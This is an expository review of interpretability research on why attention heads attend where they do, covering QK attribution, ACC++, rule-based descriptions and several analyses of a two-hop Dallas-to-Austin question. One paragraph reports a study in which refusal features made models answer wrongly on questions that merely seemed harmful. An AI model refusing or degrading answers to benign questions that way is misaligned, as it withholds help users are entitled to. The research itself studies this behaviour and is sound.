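*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* explains that studying queries and keys separately would give two lists of concepts without showing which keys matter to which queries. But with 200 active features at each token, one head has 40,000 pairs of query and key features for a single source and destination, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

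When a key-side feature has a large term with the query-side bias, the head tends to attend to tokens with that feature, whatever the destination token is.

### Aunt Sally

For the text about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues first identified the heads that carried the edge from "Sally" to the prediction, then examined the pairs that contributed to those heads' scores. They found two overlapping patterns. Some pairs favoured any name, and others favoured the names of aunts and uncles.

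They tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The OV circuits' input stayed the same, so the heads had the same information available to copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that the features mattered for directing attention.

The features at "Sally" must have come from "Aunt", one token earlier. The heads that brought the information there had high scores mainly because of pairs of "first name" features at "Sally" and features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr". The previous-token step therefore depended partly on content on this prompt. Position probably matters too, because the head should attend to the nearest title when a text has several titled names. Kamath and colleagues left this for later work.

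A head can attend to a token because of several feature matches at once. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ended in "Aunt Mary", the query-side feature for "Mary" matched a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Features for aunts' and uncles' names also matched each other independently. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. Even on this one prompt, a single label for what the head attends to would have been incomplete.

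Heads with similar attention patterns can also depend on different feature pairs. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined a head that attends from "gleam" in a poem back to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would attend from the current token to the token that followed an earlier copy of it, but this head's strongest pairs included a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

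### When the attention is the computation

Sometimes almost all the interesting computation happens in the QK circuit. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated colour.

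Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana". Those inputs did not explain why one prompt activated the first feature and the other prompt the second.

Different heads carried the input in the two cases. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads had higher scores when the colour at the destination suited the banana at the source, and discordance heads had higher scores when it did not. Each set then converted what it copied from "banana" into the corresponding feature. A graph with frozen attention would show the copying in both cases but not the comparison between the colour and the banana.

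When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a larger edit than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

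The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In these examples, a query-side feature for numbers five apart interacted with features for "5" and "6". The model seemed to detect a property of the correct sum without first calculating it.

### Finding the right option in a multiple-choice question

In another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph had an edge from the letter "B" to the output, but again did not show why the model had attended to that option.

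The heads on this edge attended to the correct option because of "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the query-side bias, so the heads generally tended to attend to correct answers. The key-side features also interacted with query-side features that indicate that a multiple-choice answer is needed, which strengthened this tendency.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further versions, they also added the features to option A or option C. They take the changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism. The edits show that the features can influence the model's choice on this question, but they don't show how the model computed the features.

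Evidence from other models is mixed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that the states at the line breaks between options often contain strong signals about whether each option is correct. But this cannot be the only mechanism, because when a prompt lists the options before the question, attention cannot carry information about the question back to the options, so their states cannot mark the right one.

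The blog post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* compares the two orders in Llama 3 models and argues that "correct answer" features do not explain multiple-choice ability in general. Its evidence comes from the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer. The post acknowledges that a "correct answer" mechanism could act indirectly or share heads with the other mechanism, and that the features may still help in specific cases. The finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the question came first, could therefore still hold.

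### Why one head is rarely enough

To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit the keys of roughly 3–10% of its heads. They suspect they needed to edit so many partly because of compensation, also called the hydra effect. When the edited heads stop attending to "Sally", later layers no longer receive the name, and heads in those layers that would have attended elsewhere attend to "Sally" instead. Blocking the prediction then requires editing those heads too.

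Freezing the attention of every head outside the edited set prevents those heads from compensating for the edit. With attention frozen this way, Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, so more than half of the original set seems to have been needed only because other heads could compensate. A test that removes one head at a time would underestimate the importance of the heads that normally produce the effect.

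Many heads can contribute to a prediction for reasons other than compensation. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". More than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the prediction. They then trained the model further with a penalty on attention connections. On average, only 0.22% of the connections stayed active, while the prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the retrained model, five heads were enough to account for 80% of the influence.

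The simpler circuit comes from the retrained GPT-2, which may have reorganised its computation. Draye and colleagues consider their result consistent with the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku on the French version of the task, where the model gives "grand" as the opposite of "petit". However, features for "opposite" acted on the query side in Haiku, and suppressing them made the model predict "petit" or its synonyms. In the retrained GPT-2, features for "opposite" acted mainly on the key side, and the queries depended on features for bracketed tokens.

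### Tokens compete for attention

QK attribution explains a single score, but a head uses the weights that softmax computes from all the scores together. Suppose there are three tokens, and a head gives "Sally" a score of 4 and the other two a score of 1 each, so "Sally" has a weight of 0.91. If one of the other scores rises to 4, the weight of "Sally" falls to 0.49, even though its own score hasn't changed.

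A large term in the score may also have no effect on the attention weight, if it is the same for every source token. If a term adds 1 to every score, removing it lowers the score for "Sally" from 4 to 3 and the other two from 1 to 0, but the weight on "Sally" is still 0.91. Ignoring normalisation and rotary positions, every term that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side bias has no effect on the weights, because the bias is the same at each source.

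Negative terms matter for the same reason. Another study in the Transformer Circuits Thread examined why models give wrong answers when a question seems harmful. Harm-detection features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side and lowered the correct answer's attention scores, so the relevant heads did not attend to it. Suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

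Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every token, including the negative pairs, so the information about competing tokens is available. They do not yet have an automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that decided the outcome, so a person has to search for them.

### ACC and its linear substitute for softmax

Franco and Crovella (2025) start instead from the attention weight. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, they search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions those components write to, without which the head would not have attended to the token. They call this approach attention-causal communication (ACC).

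Softmax makes this difficult because its output is not a sum. As their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes, the original method replaces it with a linear quantity called relative attention:

relative attention(t, s) = score(t, s) − average score of the other sources

Relative attention is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention. But it averages over all competitors equally, whereas softmax depends mostly on those with the highest scores. In the example with scores of 4, 1 and 1, relative attention is 3. Adding a fourth token with a score of −20 raises it to 10, although the new token has almost no effect on the weights. A component that lowered this irrelevant token's score would therefore receive a lot of credit.

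### How ACC++ works

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which uses the real softmax. The method needs one run of the model and no trained substitute such as a transcoder.

It first applies singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix, which splits the matrix into paired directions:

W_QK = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ, so x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) = Σ (x(t) · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · x(s))

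Each uₖ is a direction the head reads from the destination, and vₖ is the direction it matches with at the source. The number σₖ sets the strength of the match. A head has at most as many pairs as its internal width, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Earlier work found that these directions often align with meaningful features.

ACC++ then splits the state at the destination into the vectors written by each earlier component (the embedding, a head or an MLP). Each pair of a component and a direction gives one candidate signal. For component c and direction k, the candidate is the part of the component's vector o_c that lies along uₖ. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates, from 118 components and 64 directions. The original ACC chose components and directions separately, so its signals covered more directions and were harder to interpret.

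Next, ACC++ ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a gradient along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual values. Here the path starts with all scores at zero, where every source receives equal attention, and raises them in proportion to their real values. The credit of candidate i is

credit(i) = ∫ a_s(r) × (cᵢ(s) − Σⱼ aⱼ(r) cᵢ(j)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

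where cᵢ(j) is what the candidate adds to the score of source j, after division by √d, and aⱼ(r) is the attention on source j when every score is multiplied by r. The bracket compares the candidate's effect on the chosen token with its average effect on all tokens, weighted by their attention. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit. One that only pushes down a token with negligible attention gets little, because that token has substantial attention only near the start of the path. Using a path also avoids a problem with ordinary gradients, which nearly vanish when a weight is close to 1.

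ACC++ then removes the candidate with the most credit, recalculates the attention weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. This greedy procedure does not re-rank the candidates after each removal, so it finds a small set but not necessarily the smallest.

The same procedure applies to the source side, except that ACC++ removes a component's contribution along a direction at every source token at once. Source tokens compete for the head's attention, so the component matters to the extent that it raised the chosen token's score relative to the others.

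Franco and colleagues set the threshold to k/n, where n is the number of available tokens and k is between 1.5 and 2.5, so attention counts as high if it is about twice the average. They chose this range because the distribution of attention weights bends there in all the models they examined. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and they acknowledge having no general rule for setting it.

To build a circuit for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It identifies the signals that explain each head's attention, then does the same for the heads responsible for those signals, and continues until there are no heads left to explain. When a signal comes from an MLP, ACC++ does not trace what caused the MLP to write it.

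### Rotary positions

Rotary position embeddings would seem to rule out a single decomposition per head, because the matrix between the two states changes with their distance:

score before scaling = x(t)ᵀ W_Q R(t − s) W_Kᵀ x(s)

R(t − s) is a rotation, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The original ACC used a separate matrix for every distance t − s. ACC++ splits the rotation into one part for the destination's position and one for the source's, and applies each part to the corresponding state before taking the product. The matrix between the two states is then always W_Q W_Kᵀ, so each head needs only one decomposition.

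This is exact as long as W_Q and W_K lose no dimensions, which Franco and colleagues checked in the models they used. They handle bias terms in the queries and keys in a similar way. However, the directions now refer to the state after a transformation that depends on its position, rather than to the raw state.

### Smaller circuits, partly readable

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The second task involves the years of a war, and the third involves gendered pronouns. The table gives the average number of edges per circuit.

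| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Pronouns | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Years | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

The circuits overlap with those other researchers had found about as well as before, so most of the missing edges were probably unnecessary, which the circuits' small size alone would not show.

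The removals in ACC++ are calculated from one head's recorded scores, without rerunning the model. They show what that head's attention depended on, but not whether the model's answer depended on that attention or whether other components would compensate for the removal. Franco and colleagues therefore also edited the signals in the running model. On IOI, these edits changed performance more than editing random signals did, even though the edited states had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

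To interpret a signal, the researchers found the direction on the other side of the head that matches it best, then searched 10,000 texts for pairs of tokens that fit both. A language model wrote a description from the 40 best examples, and a second model used the description to try to tell other good examples from random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the good examples significantly more often than the random ones. Of the signals from 100 IOI prompts, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

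This standard separates signals from noise, but a vague description can still pass it. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small and 0.60 in Gemma, compared with 0.76 for sparse-autoencoder features in earlier work. Gemma therefore had the least readable signals, even though it had the greatest reduction in edges.

### The same head, different signals

ACC++ produces a circuit for every prompt, so it can show whether a model solves one task in several ways. Franco and colleagues compared the circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and the names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order, while in Pythia-160M they formed smaller groups by wording.

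Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the correct name whether it is the first or second of two names, but it receives different signals in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, Kelly. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 attends to the name with that mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, Justin, so that signal would not help, and the head relies on more general signals for repeated or parallel structure.

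Averaging over both kinds of prompt would correctly show that head 9 matters, but would hide that it attends for different reasons in each.

Language has a similar effect. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so some signals were shared and others were specific to one language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed. Across pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with differences in syntax and at 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. These correlations are weak evidence because four languages make only six pairs, although the correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B.

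### Describing attention with rules

QK attribution and ACC++ explain attention on one prompt at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules that hold across prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and described its features with three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
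- An absence rule keeps a feature inactive when a certain token is present. A Canadian city followed by "speaks" may favour "English", but Montreal should not.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer became more active as the word "games" was repeated.

Absence rules describe competition for attention directly. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and makes the feature less active. The feature's strongest activations would not reveal this, because they occur only in texts where the distractor is missing or weak.

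Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had such distractors. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the passages that fit a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the distractor to a text, the activation fell further with each copy.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but they worked less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, since it compared a feature's 100 strongest activations with cases where the feature was completely inactive. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the key-side features that attract attention are also the ones the head copies. An induction head breaks this assumption because it attends to a token based on what came before that token, but copies the token itself.

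### Comparing queries and keys that match

All these methods except ACC++ depend on a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid both the dictionary and any other training. They start from a property that might direct attention, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. With q for a query vector and k for a key vector, they compute

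ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the property matches − average of q kᵀ when it does not

If everything else stays the same on average, only the effect of the property remains in ΔC. The singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the number of dimensions the head uses for that property and their directions. In small heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions when the head had room for all the properties. When the head did not have enough room, the properties overlapped and the method failed to separate them.

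Lee and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In these heads, each category took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' values in the dimensions for five categories moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other.

In a harder case, prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked where one of them was. A model can find the right box by the object's identity or by its place in the order. Lee and colleagues found separate sets of directions for these two mechanisms, usually with 9 or 10 dimensions for identity and 2 or 3 for order. Editing either set shifted some of the attention, and editing both shifted most of it.

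The method can also divide each token's score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. If the directions for order and identity overlap, the method assigns the shared part to whichever comes first in the calculation. The remainder shows that something is missing more clearly than a list of the largest feature pairs does, but researchers can only test properties they have thought of.

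### Previous-token attention across several heads

Most of this research treats a head as the natural unit, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give evidence that one mechanism can span several heads. They decomposed the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, each a rank-one matrix. The decomposition is trained to favour parts that the model can do without on most inputs, even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to remove. A part of the query or key matrix can extend across all the heads in a layer.

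In the model's second layer, one head is a typical previous-token head, but several others also attend strongly to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both of which were needed on more than 96% of tokens. In several heads, the two parts interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. The heads did not seem to be copies of one another, because their OV circuits read from largely separate parts of the state. This weakly suggests that the heads share one rule for where to attend but use it to move several kinds of information.

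In this kind of sharing, several heads attend to the previous token in the unedited model, whereas compensating heads start attending to it only after an edit. Sharing and compensation both make a head look less important than it is when only that head is removed, but freezing the other heads' attention prevents only compensation. The evidence for sharing comes from one small model, and larger models may distribute this attention differently across heads.

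## One question read with several methods

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far on one short prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas, the intermediate concept, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But a model could also give the same answer without using Texas, if it had memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" together lead to "Austin".

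### A Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, computed an attribution graph for the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped features with related meanings. One path leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas. Another leads from features for the word "capital" to a group labelled "say a capital", whose features promote the names of capitals. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes both steps, and that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside them.

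The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

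They then replaced the intermediate concept with a group of California features, taken from a second graph for the same question asked about Oakland. Suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating the California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not U.S. states also worked but needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

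These edits hold features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on other features are bound to match the graph. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence for the graph. The example was also selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The groups also depend on whether a person or an automatic method sorts the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares two versions of a public graph of the Dallas question for a Gemma model. In one version a person pinned 22 features in five groups, while in the other an automatic method put 458 features in eight.

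Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features in graphs for 100 two-hop questions in Gemma-2-2B. Half the questions had a U.S. state as the intermediate concept and half had a country. The method found a group for the intermediate concept in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. An intermediate step like Texas therefore occurs with other prompts and in a model other than Haiku.

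### The same steps in individual neurons

These steps can also be found without transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced the question through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is striking because both the model and the kind of unit are different, although the team chose the neurons by hand with the earlier result in mind.

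Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Arora and colleagues also studied one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 across 50 such questions. In most cases, changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The model seems to answer with the intermediate concept when the second step fails. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, makes similar mistakes without any editing, such as answering "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

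### Where the lenses find Texas

A graph of features shows that a Texas step exists, but a lens can show at which tokens and layers the concept is readable. In the *MicroLens* viewer, each cell is the state at one token after one layer. A user can decode a cell with the logit lens or with the J-lens, which accounts for a state's average effect on later output. The viewer also estimates which earlier tokens contributed to a cell by multiplying attention weights by vector lengths. The user can then edit the cell and rerun the layers above it.

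At the "Dallas" token in Gemma-3-4B, "Texas" enters the J-lens's top five words at layer 6 of 34. The top word remains "Dallas" until layer 28, so a grid showing only the top words would hide the intermediate concept for most of the network. At the last token, "is", "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26.

The top words at "is" could also mislead a reader. "Illinois" ranks first at several layers up to layer 23, although the question has nothing to do with Illinois. This ranking may reflect a general expectation that the text is about some U.S. state. "Texas" ranks first only at layer 25.

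The researchers extended the test to 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities in other countries, which ask for the country's capital. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly, 25 from the first group and 30 from the second. The table gives the median layer at which the intermediate concept first entered the top five.

| Reading | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| State at the city token, U.S. questions | 7 | 22 |
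| Country at the city token, world questions | 15 | 24 |
| State at the last token, U.S. questions | 23 | 25 |

As a control, the researchers also looked for a state from another question. It was never in either lens's top five at the city token, and was in the top five for at most 16% of questions at the last token.

The large gap at the city token makes sense, because the logit lens shows what a hidden state would predict as the next word. The word after "Dallas" is not "Texas", but the computation at later tokens depends on which state Dallas is in. At the last token, where the answer comes next, the gap between the two lenses is much smaller.

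### Swapping the state at one token

To find out whether the model uses these readable concepts, the researchers replaced one word's direction with another's in a single cell:

h_new = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s × |h · d_old| × d_new

Here h is the original state, and d_old and d_new are the directions for the old and new words, each scaled to length 1. The dot product h · d_old measures how much of the old word the state contains. The second term removes that amount, and the third adds s times as much of the new word. If the state contains 3 units of "Texas" and s is 4, the edit removes the 3 units and adds 12 units of "California".

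The directions can come from either lens. They are the words' output vectors for the logit lens and their J-lens vectors for the J-lens.

With J-lens directions and s = 4, replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The next table shows how often such edits produced the replacement's capital.

| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
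|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random changes never succeeded. The U.S. result comes from 40 pairs of questions at layer 21, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 100%. The world result comes from layer 18. Both match the success rate of replacing the whole cell with one from a question about the other city, so the swap captures nearly everything at that position that affects the answer.

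Swapping the city worked less often than swapping the state, especially for U.S. questions. Later computation therefore seems to depend more on the state the model has already inferred at "Dallas" than on the city's name. But with s = 4, the edit adds four times as much of the new concept as it removes of the old, so it shows that the inferred state at this token can control the answer, not that the usual amount of "Texas" is necessary.

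The swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changed every token at once, so they could not show where the model reads the intermediate concept. But another test by Gurnee and colleagues supports using J-lens directions. For each concept, they averaged the model's states over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average across all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

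On 90 two-hop questions, swapping only the J-lens part of each vector produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-lens part was held at its original value throughout the run. A small part of each vector therefore accounted for most of the effect on the answer.

### The handoff between "Dallas" and "is"

The swap fails at the last token even though "Texas" is readable there. To find which token the answer depends on at each layer, *MicroLens* uses a cruder edit that needs no lens. It runs the same question about Oakland and copies one cell at a time from that run into the Dallas run.

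Copying the city token's cell changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the last token's cell changed it only from layer 25 onwards. This change between layers 24 and 25 is the handoff. The information that determines the answer is still at "Dallas" until the handoff, so an edit there can change what later tokens receive. Editing "Dallas" after that has no effect on the answer because the last token already has the information.

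The layer where the handoff happens depends on the task. In a simpler prompt with five worked examples, the model had to name the capital of Russia. Replacing the cell for "Russia" with the matching cell from the same prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but from layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow". The model may need the extra layers in the two-hop question to work out the state first, though the prompts also differ in format.

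On the Dallas question, swapping "Texas" for "California" at the last token made the model answer "California". The edit changed the model's output but not which state's capital it looked up. *MicroLens* concludes that the model computes the capital from the information at the city token, without using the "Texas" at the last token.

That conclusion fits the results, but the J-lens may give poor directions for changing the computation at the last token. In the simpler task, the researchers pushed the last token's state towards another country's capital. With logit-lens directions, at least 90% of pushes succeeded from layer 7 onwards, but J-lens directions reached that rate only from layer 28. J-lens directions worked better for swaps at the country's own token, succeeding 73% of the time at layer 20, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions. The failed swap at the last token is therefore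 weaker evidence than the cell-copying test, which doesn't depend on the choice of direction.

### Heads that connect "state", "containing" and "Dallas"

The cell-copying test locates a transfer of information from "Dallas" to "is" but doesn't identify the heads that carried it. ACC++, which traces why each head attended to a token, can identify them. Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the Dallas question in Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin".

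In their trace, the embedding of "Dallas" already identifies it as a city. A head then matches "state" with "containing" on features for completing phrases, particularly phrases with proper nouns, and moves information about "state" to "containing". Next, matching "containing" with "Dallas" adds a signal described as "predictable continuations" to the model's internal state at "Dallas". That internal state therefore carries information from the phrase "the state containing Dallas" before the model answers.

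The rest of the question reaches the last token by a separate route. Head 3 in layer 16 connects "capital" with "is". The MLP in layer 17 then writes a signal at "is" that directs head 5 in layer 18 toward geographic associations, and this head attends to "Dallas". According to Franco and colleagues, the head moves "Austin" to the last token, where two later MLPs and another head reinforce the answer.

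This trace explains why a head attended to "Dallas", which the attribution graph does not, but it leaves out how the MLP in layer 17 produced its signal. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions of the signals suggestive rather than conclusive, and the description "predictable continuations" is vague enough to fit many other phrases.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The table compares what the methods reveal about the Dallas question.

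| Method and model | What it names | Tokens it implicates | What it omits | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Groups of features for Texas, capitals and Austin | "capital", "Dallas" | Why heads attended where they did | Finds a Texas step and a shortcut |
| Neuron circuit, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Six groups of MLP neurons | "capital", "state", "Dallas", "is" | Why heads attended where they did | Same groups as in Haiku, but changing "state" has no effect on the top answer |
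| Logit lens and J-lens, Gemma-3-4B | Words readable in each state | "Dallas", then "is" | Where the information came from and whether the model uses it | Both find Texas, but the J-lens finds it much earlier at "Dallas" |
| Swaps and cell copying, Gemma-3-4B | The token and layers at which an edit changes the answer | "Dallas" up to layer 24, "is" from layer 25 | The heads and MLPs involved | Confirm the Texas step at "Dallas" but not at "is" |
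| ACC++, Gemma-2 2B | Heads, MLPs and the signals between them | "state", "containing", "Dallas", "capital", "is" | What caused an MLP to write a signal | Agrees on the transfer from "Dallas" to "is", but describes no Texas step |

The accounts agree most closely on the route. In Gemma-3-4B, the handoff happens about 70% of the way through the network, and in Gemma-2 2B, the head that reads "Dallas" is at about the same relative depth. The experiments used different methods and different models, though both are Gemma models.

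ACC++ is the only method here whose account of the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model is unlikely to be the reason, because Patel and colleagues found groups for the intermediate concept in nearly all their graphs of the same model. A more likely reason is that ACC++ looks for signals that direct attention. If MLPs at "Dallas" compute the state and a head then copies the result, ACC++ can identify the head and the copying without finding Texas.

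The accounts also differ on "state". It matters for attention in the ACC++ trace, yet changing the six "state" neurons in Llama didn't change the top answer. "Capital" and "Dallas" may be enough to favour "Austin", or Llama may represent "state" largely outside those neurons. Replacing "state" with "country" in the prompt would help to decide between these explanations, because the correct answer would then be Washington, D.C.

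It is less clear where the second step happens. The "say a capital" neuron in Llama is described as active on "is" in statements about state capitals, which suggests that at least part of this step happens at the last token. In Gemma-3-4B, the failed swaps suggest that the model has already used the state at the city token. The two models may work differently, or the J-lens swap may miss how Gemma represents the state at "is". Running the same edits on both models would distinguish between these explanations.

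### Do questions about other countries use a shortcut?

In the *MicroLens* study, U.S. and world questions show different patterns at the last token. For U.S. questions, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases under the J-lens, at median layers of 23 and 27 respectively. For world questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. *MicroLens* suggests the model may have memorised a direct link from city to capital.

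Swapping the country at the city token changed the answer in 98% of pairs, slightly more than for U.S. questions. If the model relied only on such a link, the swap should have had no effect. The model could be working out the capital at the city token and passing both the country and the capital to the last token together. The order in which they become readable at the last token would then be weak evidence of the order in which the model computed them.

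The same caution applies to U.S. questions. At the last token, the state appears before the capital, as one would expect if the model were taking two steps there. But swapping the state at that token almost never produces the new state's capital. The swaps at the city token are better evidence of two steps than the order in which the state and capital appear.

Both routes may also operate together, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. An edit that adds four times as much of the new country as it removes of the old one might override a memorised link that would otherwise have been enough. Patel and colleagues' results also suggest that the country plays some role. Only three of their 100 graphs lacked a group for the intermediate concept, so the graphs for at least 47 of the 50 questions about countries had one. But they studied Gemma-2-2B, and a model can represent the country while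 also using a shortcut.

The choice of questions may exaggerate the shortcut. Gemma-3-4B answered some world questions with the country, such as "Switzerland" for Zurich, which suggests it had no reliable direct link from those cities to the capital. The study excluded these questions because the answers were wrong, so the 30 that remained may include an unusually large share of memorised pairs. To measure the shortcut directly, researchers could remove the country from the city token's state without putting another in its place. If the model still named the right capital, the direct link would be enough on its own to produce the answer.

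## Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A concept can be readable in a hidden state without the model using it there. When Gemma-3-4B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the J-lens shows "Texas" at the last token, but swapping it there for "California" almost never makes the model answer "Sacramento".

Testing whether a model uses content at a given token and layer requires an intervention: the model uses it if changing the content there, while leaving the rest of the state alone, changes the output in the way the content's role predicts. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call content deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Content is inert if a researcher can decode it but it plays no such role. Content that is inert when the model answers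 one question can be deployable when it answers another.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use *PatchLens*, a browser tool for beginners, to copy the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum. The model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the copied state. But because the whole state is copied, the experiment can't show whether "France", "Paris" or something unreadable changed the answer.

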